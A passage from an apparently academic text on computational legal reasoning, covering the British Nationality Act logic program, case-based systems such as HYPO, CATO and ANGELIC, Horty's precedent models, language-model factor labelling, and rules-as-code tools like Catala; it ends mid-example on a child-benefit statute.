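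6. Peter was alive on 16 January 1984 and had neither renounced his citizenship nor been deprived of it, so he was still a British citizen.

If the user types "how" after the verdict, the program prints the derivation one level at a time. It first shows the last rule it used and the conditions it found to be met, and the user can then ask how it established any of them.

An intervention test on Peter's case has to allow for a second route to citizenship. Suppose the tester changes only Peter's place of birth, to France. Section 1(1) no longer applies, but a child born abroad to a British parent can be a citizen by descent, provided the parent is not also a citizen by descent. William was born in the United Kingdom, so the verdict should still be "citizen", now under a different section. A system that still cited section 1(1) would fail the test even though its verdict was right.

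The program meets the definition, as long as its builders publish the engine as well as the rules. Prolog tries rules in the order they appear, and Sergot and colleagues warn that it sometimes loops endlessly and misses conclusions that follow from its rules. A reader who had only the rules might therefore derive a verdict that the program never reaches.

### When nobody can show the contrary

Steps 2 and 3 of Peter's derivation rely on something nobody had shown. The program handles "not" by *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if every way of proving it fails. This suits a rule with exceptions. Section 11(1) made people like William citizens, and section 11(2) excluded some of them. The program tries to prove that William is excluded, and if it can't, it proceeds as if he is not.

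Negation as failure is safe only under the closed world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. Sergot and colleagues point out that this assumption would be wrong if another statute provided a route to citizenship, and lawyers often find it hard to be sure they have every relevant provision. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski explains that if the rules give sufficient conditions for citizenship, negation as failure makes them necessary as well, whether or not Parliament intended that. He suggests allowing negation as failure only where the programmer has explicitly declared the list of conditions complete. Section 37(4) of the Act contains roughly this kind of declaration, since it rules out acquiring any of the Act's forms of citizenship except under the Act.

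Abandoned babies caused more trouble. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might write this as "not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]" and apply negation as failure to both uses of "not". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program then reasons as follows:

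1. It tries to prove that the baby had a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It treats this as proof of the contrary, so the presumption in section 1(2) does not apply.
4. It finds no citizenship under that section.

The Act is meant to produce the opposite result, because the presumption exists to help a child about whom nobody knows anything. Sergot and colleagues therefore kept negation as failure for the outer "not" but required positive evidence for the inner one. In their repaired version, showing the contrary requires identifying both parents and establishing that neither was a citizen or settled in the country. The Act is too large for them to have written out every way of failing to be a citizen, so the program prompts the user for these answers.

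Both versions would be faithful by construction. The faulty one would refuse foundlings under section 1(2) and correctly give as its reason that it could find no qualifying parent. Its mistake is to put the burden of proof on the wrong side. When the facts are unknown, the choice between the two kinds of "not" decides who loses, so a programmer who overlooks the difference can reverse the law by using the wrong one.

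The first part of the Act gives six routes to British citizenship. An applicant needs only one to succeed, so a refusal depends on all six failing. To explain a refusal fully, the program would have to list every route and the condition that failed on each. It should also distinguish conditions that the evidence disproved from conditions that nobody proved, because an applicant can fix an unproved condition by finding a document.

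New information can also overturn a verdict that was correct when the program gave it. If someone later identifies a foundling's parents and neither qualified, the program must withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues note that the Act makes no provision for this, and they suspect its drafters never thought of it.

Kowalski also discusses section 40(5), which forbids the Secretary of State to deprive someone of citizenship unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. A programmer could carelessly encode this as "if the Secretary of State has deprived someone of citizenship, he was satisfied about the public good". The program would then infer the justification from the fact that he had acted, and the rule would not restrain him. Kowalski adds the minister's satisfaction as a condition to each rule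 that permits deprivation, so the minister has no power to act without it.

### What people settled before the program ran

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, with no expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules, and a demonstration version with about 150 of them ran on a small computer by December. The team showed its work to Home Office officials in January 1984. They had tested the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people and never meant it to become a fully working system. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an entry in a research project's survey of legal technology, also classes it as a proof of concept.

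Sadri could not copy the text directly, because later sections changed the meaning of earlier ones. A first draft of the rule for section 1(1) concluded only that a child "is a British citizen". But section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the rules also had to record the section under which a person became a citizen and the date. Another provision makes a man the "father" only of his legitimate children, and section 47 allows the parents' later marriage to make a child legitimate. A man can therefore become a father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent also needed a date.

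The team had to decide how to fill some gaps in the Act. For example, the Act does not say when a foundling becomes a citizen. Treating the child as if section 1(1) applied suggests the date of birth, but that date may be unknown, so the team used the day the child was found. They considered this a reasonable approximation, but they could easily have chosen otherwise.

The user also makes legal decisions. To settle William's status, the user had to say whether William had the right to live in the United Kingdom under the Immigration Act 1971, which is a legal conclusion about another complicated statute. Sergot and colleagues suggest that an expert or a second program could supply it. For vague terms such as "good character", they assumed the condition was met and attached it to the answer, so the program might report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This makes the assumption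 explicit, but the user still has to decide the hardest part of the question.

The program handles discretion in a similar way. Where the Act lets the Secretary of State extend a time limit if he "thinks fit", the program has a second rule that includes his decision as a condition. The derivation then accurately records that the minister thought fit, but gives no reason why, much like the tribunal that records "the claim fails" as its reason. Section 44(2) of the Act, which Kowalski quotes, relieves the minister of any duty to give reasons for discretionary decisions, so no encoding of the Act could supply them.

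### Gardner's hard questions

Most of the rules in the Nationality Act program are written as if each question has an answer. Anne Gardner's program, which she developed for a Stanford dissertation and described in a 1987 book, could also conclude that a question was open. It analysed law exam problems about whether an exchange of messages had created a contract. In *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, Gardner (1983) wanted it to distinguish questions it had enough information to settle from those on which competent lawyers could take either side.

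The program keeps track of the legal relations between two parties as events occur. The parties begin with none, and a message may move them to a state in which an offer is pending. According to *Area Exam*, nine conditions must be met for that move. Some of these involve terms that no rule fully defines, and for those the program uses everyday knowledge and examples from decided cases. Roughly, it treats a question as easy if these sources give one answer, and as hard if they conflict or give none.

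In one problem, a buyer writes that it has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the other company will supply one. This might be an offer to buy or only an inquiry. A reply of "we accept" can create a contract if the message was an offer, but is itself at most an offer if the message was an inquiry. When the program cannot resolve such a question, it produces a tree with a branch for each answer and continues the analysis along both.

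Gardner's program derives its conclusions on easy questions from recorded facts, and those derivations can serve as reasons. On hard questions it gives no verdict, but a judge could choose a branch and the program could then derive the result. The parties would see exactly where the judge's opinion entered the decision, though not why the judge held it. This seems better than assuming that an applicant has good character, because the program works out the consequences of both answers and shows that somebody still has to choose between them.

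However, sorting questions into easy and hard is also a decision. If the builder stored no example in which a message like the buyer's was only an inquiry, the program might classify the question as easy and shut out an argument that a lawyer could have won with. The sorting method is therefore part of $h$, and the builder has to publish it with the stored examples. Evens, in a review of the book, treats distinguishing the problems a program can handle from those it can't as one of the main difficulties in modelling legal reasoning. Gardner's program performed adequately, but only on a narrow class of exam problems, where the facts are agreed and an examiner has chosen what to include. That is weak evidence of how it would sort questions in a real dispute.

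### One reading of the law

In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) restates his 1986 attack on the Imperial College work. He reproduces the rule for section 1(1) and doubts that it represents how judges interpret legislation. In his view, the law has no fixed core that someone could write down. He argues that people interpret a statute in a social setting, usually in opposition to someone who wants it to mean something else, and that the programmers removed this setting and kept only one interpretation.

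Leith supports this with interviews with barristers. One, who worked on licensing, said that the courts had defined every word of the statute and that clients would pay to argue any tiny point. Another said that it matters who the judge is in all but very few cases. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two people in court, each waving a printout in their own favour. He also observes that judges did not seem to want such tools. For example, a program to help magistrates with sentencing never got beyond demonstrations.

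The programmers' main reply is that they had a more modest aim. Sergot and colleagues state that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning, and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Others in the field similarly distinguished a model of the law from a model of how lawyers think. Leith reports that Sergot later rejected most or all of Leith's criticisms. But Leith also quotes Sergot writing in 1982 that a statute expressed in logic can function as a program that "interprets the law", a larger claim than the one in the 1986 article.

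The team's modest aim is a good answer to the charge that it was trying to replace lawyers, but its own experience supports Leith's charge that encoding a statute means interpreting it. Somebody had to choose the day on which a foundling becomes a citizen and notice that "unless the contrary is shown" needed two kinds of "not". These were legal choices, and a student made the first draft of them without a lawyer. If an agency adopted such a program as its official code, those choices would bind people who did not know about them.

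But Leith's evidence comes from people whose job is to argue contested cases. Most children born in Britain to a British mother will never need a barrister to establish their nationality, and a program that handled only such cases would still handle a great many. Conflicting printouts from two programs might also be more useful than he allows. If both programs use the same engine, their results can differ only because their facts or rules differ, and the lawyers can compare the derivations line by line to find the difference. For example, one printout might date a foundling's citizenship from her birth and the other from three days later, when a passer-by found her. The court would then know what was in dispute, though a judge would still have to decide which date is right.

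## Deciding by comparison with precedents

Where the law leaves an important word undefined, as it did with "income" in *Macomber*, lawyers argue from decided cases. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, a program that argued this way about trade secrets. In these disputes, a business (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor (the defendant) wrongly took its confidential information. For the claim to succeed, according to Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*, the information must have value, the plaintiff must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and the defendant must have either used it knowing it was confidential or acquired it by dubious means such as bribery.

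### HYPO on one dispute

*Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) demonstrates the program on the facts of *Crown Industries v. Kawneer* (1971). Crown developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers and sold it to five retail establishments. It also disclosed information about the pack to a third party, and one of its employees disclosed information to Kawneer. Kawneer spent six years developing a competing pack, and Crown sued.

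HYPO compares cases along 13 *dimensions* rather than by their raw facts, which would not help much because cases that lawyers treat as alike can look very different. Bench-Capon recalls a famous series of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all were dangerous without looking it. Each dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. It has conditions for applying, a value and a direction. For example, Disclose-Secrets applies if the plaintiff has disclosed the supposed secret. Its value is the number of outsiders who learned it, and a larger number weakens the plaintiff's position.

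This was the only dimension that fully applied to Crown. Three others were *near misses*, meaning that the facts met some but not all of their conditions. One of these, Restricted-Disclose, helps a plaintiff if the outsiders who were told the secret agreed to keep it. Crown had disclosed information to outsiders, but none of them had agreed to keep it secret.

HYPO next arranges its precedents in a *claim lattice*, a diagram with the new case at the top and the most similar precedents nearest to it. One precedent is closer than another if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other does, and at least one more. In a dispute about blind rivets that Bench-Capon describes, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two, but neither ranked above the other because the first did not share both of the dimensions that the second did.

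For Crown, the closest precedents were *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, which the defendants had won. *Data General*, which the plaintiff had won, would have been closer still if Restricted-Disclose had applied. From this lattice HYPO builds an argument in three steps:

1. It cites precedents for Kawneer. The defendants in *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* won where the plaintiffs had disclosed secrets to outsiders, so Kawneer should win too.
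2. It responds for Crown with a distinction and a counterexample. The plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* disclosed to 100 outsiders and Crown to only seven, while the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite disclosing to 6,000.
3. It rebuts this for Kawneer. In *Data General* the outsiders agreed to keep the secret, and in Crown's case they did not.

According to the article's text, Crown disclosed to five outsiders, which is the number of retail buyers. The number in the printed argument is seven, perhaps because someone also counted the third party and Kawneer.

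HYPO can also vary the facts to test how the argument would change. If the outsiders had agreed to keep Crown's secret, *Data General* would have become the closest precedent. Crown could then have used it to answer *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, where nobody had made such an agreement.

HYPO has now generated arguments for both sides, and it stops without a verdict. Ashley and Rissland think such disputes seldom have one right answer, so the output must always present alternatives. The program can report that Kawneer has the stronger argument, since only Kawneer has a closest precedent in its favour. The real court also found for Kawneer and relied on *Midland-Ross*. But HYPO has no rule that turns the stronger argument into a decision, so in the definition's notation it has no $h$, just as McCarty's account of *Macomber* had none. If a judge read the printout and ruled for Kawneer, the printout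 would not show whether the judge found the rebuttal convincing or had disliked Crown from the start.

### Programs that give an answer

CATO, which Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built to teach law students, replaced dimensions with 26 *factors*, which are recurring patterns of fact. Thirteen favour the plaintiff and 13 the defendant. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, points out that the absence of a factor does not generally help the other side. Security measures are the exception, with one factor for plaintiffs who took them and another for plaintiffs who took none. A plaintiff whose measures were weak may have neither factor.

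A factor is either present or absent, which makes cases easier to compare but discards information. Disclosure to seven outsiders and disclosure to 6,000 both become "disclosed to outsiders", so Crown could no longer distinguish *Midland-Ross* by the number of outsiders.

CATO also placed its factors in a hierarchy, with 11 broader concerns above them and five legal issues at the top. The hierarchy lets a party *downplay* a difference between two cases. If the defendant in a precedent used deception and the defendant in the new case used bribery, the plaintiff can reply that both are improper ways of getting information. If no factor in the new case can replace the missing one, the opponent can emphasise the difference instead. CATO still left the decision to the user.

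Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley obtained answers with issue-based prediction (IBP), which uses fixed rules to divide a case into issues. Under these rules, the plaintiff wins only if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. Misappropriation requires either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP settles each issue from the factors that bear on it, with the help of past cases. It gives special treatment to factors that almost always decide a case, such as competitors already knowing the information.

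The ANGELIC method, to use its later name, turns even more of the case law into rules. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015), in *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, converted CATO's hierarchy into a Prolog program with an ordered list of tests for each of 18 questions. To decide whether the defendant used the plaintiff's information, it goes down this list until a test applies:

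```
Accept if the two products are identical.
Accept if the information saved the defendant time or expense.
Accept if the plaintiff's former employee brought development materials along.
Reject if the defendant developed its product independently.
Otherwise accept.
```

The program prints each conclusion and adds "accepted that" to any it reached by default. A losing defendant can therefore see that nobody proved it had used the information. The first version consulted no precedents, because the analysts had built their understanding of the law into the tests and their order.

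Researchers test such programs by comparing their answers with the courts' decisions. *Factors, Issues and Values*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, collects the results. HYPO and CATO give no verdicts, so Brüninghaus and Ashley wrote versions that do. Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, learned how strongly each of the same factors is associated with a win.

| Program | Right | Wrong | No answer | Published accuracy |
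|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% |
| Version of CATO | 152 | 19 | 22 | 77.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% |
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% |
| ANGELIC, first version | 25 | 7 | 0 | 78.1% |
| ANGELIC, revised | 31 | 1 | 0 | 96.8% |

The first four rows come from a collection of 186 cases, although the counts for CATO add up to 193 and nobody has explained why. The last two rows come from 32 cases. When the version of HYPO gave an answer, it was right 93 per cent of the time. Naive Bayes does not compare precedents, yet it came within about five percentage points of IBP, so the list of factors seems to account for much of the cases' predictability.

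ANGELIC at first decided 25 of 32 cases correctly, only three more than a program that always answered "plaintiff" would have. It got all ten of the defendants' wins right but missed seven of the plaintiffs' 22. Five of these mistakes occurred because the program always found for the defendant if someone could have reverse-engineered the product. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues traced the errors to particular tests and revised those tests after rereading the decisions. In one decision, *Goldberg v. Medtronic*, the court had held that the defendant could not rely on lawful ways of learning the idea that it had not actually used. Since they scored the revised program on the same 32 cases, its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. The revision does show that a person can find and repair a mistake when the program's steps are open to inspection.

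These programs predict what courts will do, but an agency could adopt one as its decision procedure. The agency's stated reasons would necessarily match how it decided the case if it published the factors it found, the tests, any precedents the program uses and how the program searches them.

### When a precedent forces the result

IBP and ANGELIC answer nearly every question, but only by adding rules their builders devised. A more cautious program would return a verdict only when the precedents leave no choice. The philosopher John Horty has worked out when precedents force a decision. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) examines how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them free to deal with new situations.

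The simpler of his two accounts is the *result model*. Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent in which the factors $P$ favoured the plaintiff and the factors $D$ favoured the defendant. In a new case, the corresponding factors are $P'$ and $D'$. The precedent forces a win for the plaintiff if

$$P \subseteq P' \quad \text{and} \quad D' \subseteq D.$$

For a precedent to decide a new case, the new case must have every factor that favoured the winner of the precedent, and no factor against that side that was absent from the precedent. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, because a side that won with a weaker case should win all the more with a stronger one.

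Here are three invented precedents and two new cases:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alder* | security measures, deception | disclosed to outsiders | plaintiff |
| *Birch* | security measures | disclosed to outsiders, reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| *Cedar* | nondisclosure agreement | reverse-engineerable | plaintiff |
| *Elm* (new) | security measures, deception, nondisclosure agreement | disclosed to outsiders | |
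| *Fir* (new) | security measures, deception, nondisclosure agreement | disclosed to outsiders, reverse-engineerable | |

*Alder* requires a decision for the plaintiff in *Elm*. Both factors that favoured the plaintiff in *Alder* are present in *Elm*, and the only factor against the plaintiff in *Elm* was also present in *Alder*. *Birch* does not help the defendant, who has only one of the two factors that favoured the winning side in that case.

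The precedents leave *Fir* open. *Alder* and *Cedar* do not force a win for the plaintiff, because nobody in *Alder* could have reverse-engineered the product and nobody in *Cedar* had disclosed the secret to outsiders. *Birch* does not force a win for the defendant, because the plaintiff in that case had no deception or nondisclosure agreement to rely on. Under the rule, a court applies one precedent at a time, so it cannot combine *Alder*, where the plaintiff won despite the disclosure, with *Cedar*, where the plaintiff won despite the reverse engineering. No court has yet weighed both of the defendant's factors against the plaintiff's three.

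A precedent forces the result exactly when the losing side cannot distinguish it by pointing to a factor. This rule is closely related to HYPO's second step.

In *Elm*, the reasons are faithful. The record $r$ is the list of factors, and $h$ consists of the *a fortiori* rule and the stored precedents. The statement "the plaintiff wins because of *Alder*" describes how the program reached its verdict, and the defendant can check it by comparing two short lists. If a tester deletes "deception" from the record, *Alder* no longer applies and the program must withdraw its verdict. If the tester instead deletes "nondisclosure agreement", the verdict must stay the same, because *Alder* did not depend on that factor.

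The rule assumes that a factor favours the same side whatever other factors are present. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues repeat a counterexample about Henry, who dislikes jogging in heat or in rain but likes jogging in the rain on a hot day. If legal factors combined in this way, an additional factor "for" the plaintiff could weaken the plaintiff's case. The program would then give a wrong verdict, even though its stated reasons would be the ones it used to decide.

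Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent forces a win for the plaintiff in a new case and another forces a win for the defendant. This would happen here if a court had ignored *Alder* and found for the defendant on exactly the facts of *Elm*. The agency would then need a published rule for choosing between the two decisions, such as preferring the higher court or the later date.

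Horty's other account, the *reason model*, uses only the factors that the earlier court relied on to find for the winner. If the court in *Alder* relied on the deception alone, a later plaintiff with no security measures could also rely on *Alder*, as long as nothing counted against that plaintiff except disclosure to outsiders. In this model, a decision ranks one set of reasons above another. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that this describes what courts mainly do better than the idea that they create and modify rules.

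The reason model settles more cases but requires someone to interpret the earlier opinion. Bench-Capon interprets the opinion in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had taken security measures and had a unique product, but the defendant argued that others could easily copy it. The court rejected this argument without mentioning that the product was unique, so Bench-Capon reads the decision as ranking security measures alone above ease of copying. Lawyers often find it hard to say which facts a court relied on, and two careful readers could extract different reasons from the same opinion.

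For this purpose, the opinion need not give the judge's real motive. If Hutcheson had decided *Alder* on a hunch and then given deception as his reason in the opinion, later courts would still have to follow the published reason. A program that applied a precedent could give entirely faithful reasons for its own verdict even if the precedent's opinion was a rationalisation.

### When no precedent does

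With 13 factors on each side, there are $2^{26}$ possible combinations, or about 67 million. *Alder* forces a win for the plaintiff in any case that has security measures, deception and no defendant factor except possibly disclosure to outsiders, whether or not any of the other 11 plaintiff factors are present. This covers $2^{11} \times 2 = 4{,}096$ combinations, or one in 16,384. Since the largest collection in these tests had 186 precedents, most combinations must be open. Real disputes tend to resemble earlier ones, so the proportion of them that are open is probably much lower. The version of HYPO abstained in 27 per cent of its test cases. But as Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues observe, a court cannot abstain, so it has to settle open cases some other way.

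The simplest arrangement is to leave *Fir* to a judge. The program can narrow the question by showing how each precedent falls short, but it cannot show why the judge answers it as she does. Her opinion will be as hard to verify as any other. Her decision then becomes a precedent and can force results in later cases. Since $h$ changes each time this happens, the agency has to record which precedents the program held on the day of each verdict.

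A published default would remove the need for a judge. Under one such default, the plaintiff loses unless a precedent forces a win. The reasons would be faithful in every case, but the plaintiff in *Fir* would lose only because no earlier court had faced that combination of facts.

IBP's method of dividing a case into issues is more attractive because it gets more out of each precedent. If there were five issues, each with three factors on either side, there would be only 320 combinations to settle. Suppose an analyst decides that disclosure to outsiders bears only on whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, reverse engineering only on whether it was valuable, and deception only on misappropriation. The program can then decide *Fir* as follows:

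1. The plaintiff in *Alder* won the case, so it must have won on secrecy, with security measures on its side and a disclosure against it. The plaintiff in *Fir* is at least as well placed on that issue.
2. The plaintiff in *Cedar* must have won on value, even though others could have reverse-engineered the product. The plaintiff in *Fir* is at least as well placed here too.
3. The deception establishes misappropriation, and no factor in *Fir* counts against it, so the plaintiff wins.

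*Birch* is no obstacle, because the plaintiff there may have lost for lack of evidence that the defendant had done anything improper. But if the analyst had decided that disclosure to outsiders also bears on value, no single precedent would cover both of the defendant's factors on that issue, and *Fir* would still be open. Researchers disagree about such assignments. Bench-Capon departs from an earlier scheme by listing security measures under value as well as secrecy, because this fits the decision in *Mason* better. The agency has to publish these assignments as part of $h$, because they can decide a case. The same is true of programs that settle open cases by ranking the purposes behind the factors.

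An agency could also let an opaque model decide and use precedents only to explain the result. Bench-Capon discusses a proposal to run a case-based program in parallel with a machine-learning system to explain that system's decisions. If the model chose the plaintiff in *Fir*, the program could cite *Alder*, and if it chose the defendant, the program could cite *Birch*. The explanation would look like HYPO's argument, but it would be post hoc. Bench-Capon objects instead that such explanations list every possible rebuttal and leave the user to work out which succeeded.

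### Who decides that a factor is present

So far, this section has taken the list of factors as given, but somebody has to read the case and write that list. In the dispute about blind rivets, the outcome depended largely on whether the plaintiff's security measures were adequate. If a program took "security measures" as an input, whoever entered it would already have answered the question the parties were litigating. Bench-Capon warns that the factor lists in his article are his own, for illustration, and that nobody should rely on them in court.

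The analyst usually identifies the factors in a precedent from the judge's opinion, which probably inflates the accuracy figures in the table. A judge writes the opinion after reaching a decision and chooses which facts to mention, so the factors found there may already favour the winner. With a new case file, the analyst has no opinion to work from.

Researchers now give much of this work to language models. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) used 174 American opinions about whether police had reasonable suspicion that a driver was carrying drugs. Experts and language models labelled the factors in each opinion, such as nervous behaviour, and two statistical methods predicted from the labels whether the court had found reasonable suspicion. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the two methods scored 0.56 and 0.66 with the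 experts' labels, 0.52 and 0.61 with labels from Llama 3, an open model, and 0.32 and 0.41 with labels from GPT-4o. When models also had to draw up the list of factors, the best score was 0.36. These differences are based on a few dozen test cases, and the models are now old. The researchers also had the models concentrate on the court's analysis and conclusion in each opinion, where the judge has already picked out the facts that support the result.

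A model can also suggest labels for an expert to check. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes such an experiment on the same type of opinion. The suggestions made the experts faster without making their labels worse, and the experts did not rely on them completely.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, report a much higher figure for CATO's 26 factors. Human review confirmed the models' labels on 217 of 220 passages. But a language model had written each two-to-four-sentence passage to express a particular factor, and the researchers kept only the passages whose labels matched that factor. A simple classifier using only words and pairs of words could also tell the factors apart almost perfectly, so the wording may have made them easy to identify. The study did not test real case files, which are long, contain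 many factors at once and include disputed facts.

Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to know whether the factors correspond to patterns inside small language models. In the smallest of the three they examined, the same internal feature was the best single predictor of two factors: that somebody could have reverse-engineered the product, and that the defendant actually did. A court might treat these very differently, as *Goldberg* shows. Zhang and Ashley suggest checking whether models that confuse the two rely on shared features, but have not yet done so.

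Labelling the factors in a case is a different task from comparing cases whose factors are known. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on pairs of cases already described by CATO's factors. The models were good at listing the distinctions between a precedent and a new case, but much worse at identifying the significant ones, meaning those that a party can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay. They gave exactly the right set of significant distinctions in only 11 to 34 per cent of 253 problems. This standard is strict, since leaving out one distinction made an answer wrong, and more recent models may do better. But there is little reason to give a language model this task, because a short rule-based program produced the correct answers. It would be sensible to have a language model propose the factors and a program compare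 the cases.

The definition permits this arrangement, with the model as part of $g$. However, a model that has read the whole file could form an impression of who deserves to win and lean towards the factors that favour that side, like the judge who fills in her checklist to suit a result. An agency could reduce this risk by asking the model about one factor at a time and not showing it the precedents. It could also require the model to quote the passage that supports each label. A defendant could then argue that the passage does not show deception, even though nobody would know whether the passage led the model to that label.

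## Official rules written as executable code

The Imperial College team encoded the British Nationality Act from outside government, so its interpretation was not binding. Under *rules as code*, a public body publishes a program alongside the text of its rules, or sometimes instead of it. The program calculates from a person's circumstances what they can claim or must pay.

Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, propose that governments issue an official version of laws and regulations that computers can apply directly. Without one, each bank, employer or agency that needs a rule in its software has to translate the text separately. The OECD (2020), which published their paper, calls the resulting inconsistencies and errors a "translation gap" and argues that a single official version would reduce it. But a mistake in the official version reaches everybody, and there may be no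 other version to compare it with. If twenty payroll companies each encode a tax rule, a mistake by one affects only its own customers, and comparing its figures with the others' may reveal it.

OpenFisca, open-source software from France that calculates taxes and benefits, is one tool for writing such programs. The OECD paper's case studies come from New Zealand, France and Canada, according to *Cracking the code*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the paper. "Rules as code" has no settled definition, as COHUBICOL observes, and the phrase covers programs with quite different legal effects.

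### Which version governs

A benefits calculator on a government website explains the law. If it wrongly shows that a mother does not qualify, the text of the statute still governs and she can apply anyway, though she might not if she believes the result.

When an agency's payment system applies the law, the legal text normally governs, and a claimant can ask a court to overturn a result that conflicts with it. In Australia, for example, only the courts can conclusively interpret a statute, so an agency's program is just one reading of it. Australian courts also decide only live disputes, so the agency cannot ask them to approve its reading before it starts using the system, and the code determines how much people are paid until someone sues.

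A legislature could also enact code as the law itself. Legislatures already enact formulas and tables, but if they enacted a whole program alongside a text, they would have to decide how to resolve conflicts between the two. If the code prevailed, a programming error would be law until the legislature repealed it, but if the text prevailed, nobody could safely rely on the code alone. The legislature could also give both versions equal authority, as Canada does with the English and French versions of its federal statutes, and leave the courts to reconcile them.

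The governing version determines whether a decision is lawful, but not whether its stated reasons are faithful. When an agency's program computes the verdict, the $h$ in the definition is the code that ran. Agencies usually explain a refusal by citing the statute. If the code departs from the statute, that citation is only a plausible reason, because the quoted rule did not produce the refusal. To give faithful reasons, the agency would have to publish the code's version of the rule, including its mistakes.

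### Catala

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, blame many failures of official software on the gap between the statute and the program. Nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax authority had implemented the rules incorrectly. The French military's payroll involved 174 bonuses and supplements, and some military spouses received three cents in pay. The state had to scrap the payroll system after three attempts to modernise it.

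Catala is a programming language for statutes, designed to reduce the distance between the law and the code that implements it. The programmer copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, then does the same for the next paragraph, so a lawyer can check the code against the law one paragraph at a time. The language uses long keywords instead of compact symbols because the lawyers who helped design it found the keywords easier to read.

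The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, on the profit from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years, but later paragraphs change the result in many cases. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000, (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and (b)(3) withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

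Programmers usually put special cases first and finish with a rule for everything else, whereas statutes start with the general rule and add exceptions later. Catala lets the programmer keep the statute's order. Simplified, the code for the cap is:

```
Cap = $250,000                                  [paragraph (b)(1)]

Exception: cap = $500,000                       [paragraph (b)(2)(A)]
    if the couple files a joint return, and
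       at least one spouse meets the ownership test, and
       both spouses meet the residence test, and
       neither used the exemption in the last two years.
```

Suppose a couple sell their home at a profit of $400,000. The wife owned it, both lived there for three years, and neither has sold another home recently. The exception applies, so all the profit is exempt. If the husband had lived there for only one year, the exception would not apply. Under another paragraph, the couple's cap would be the sum of the caps each spouse would have if unmarried. Hers would be $250,000 and his would be zero, so they would pay tax on $150,000.

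Even paragraph (a) required two interpretations, both of which are now visible in the code. Catala has no built-in definition of a year, because years differ in length, so the programmer had to convert "2 years" into days. A tax regulation sets the year at 365 days for this purpose, which gives 730 days. The programmer also had to notice that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not overlap.

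Catala's treatment of exceptions is based on *default logic*, a formal way of drawing conclusions that hold unless an exception defeats them. It represents a rule with exceptions as

$$\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \mid p :\!- c \rangle,$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions, $p$ is the rule's own condition and $c$ is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.
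- If exactly one applies, the answer is that exception's result.
- If none applies and $p$ is true, the answer is $c$.
- If none applies and $p$ is false, the rule gives no answer.

An exception can have its own exceptions. The programmer specifies in the source code which rule overrides which, so a reader can see the ranking without running the program.

The program also stops if a date or sum of money it needs is missing. But it treats a legal condition, such as meeting the residence test, as false until a rule makes it true. A programmer using Catala to encode the presumption about abandoned babies would therefore still have to think about the burden of proof, as the Imperial College team did.

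Before a computer can run Catala code, another program has to translate it into an ordinary programming language. An error in this translation could make the program follow rules different from those on the page. Merigoux and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove that the central steps of the translation are correct. The proof cannot show that the programmer understood the statute, so they recommend that a Catala programmer and a lawyer write the code together.

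### A small benefit, worked through

Suppose a statute on child benefit has three articles:

1. A household receives €100 a month for each child.
2. If the household's income is above €60,000 a year, it receives €50 for each child.
3. For a child with a disability, the household receives €150.

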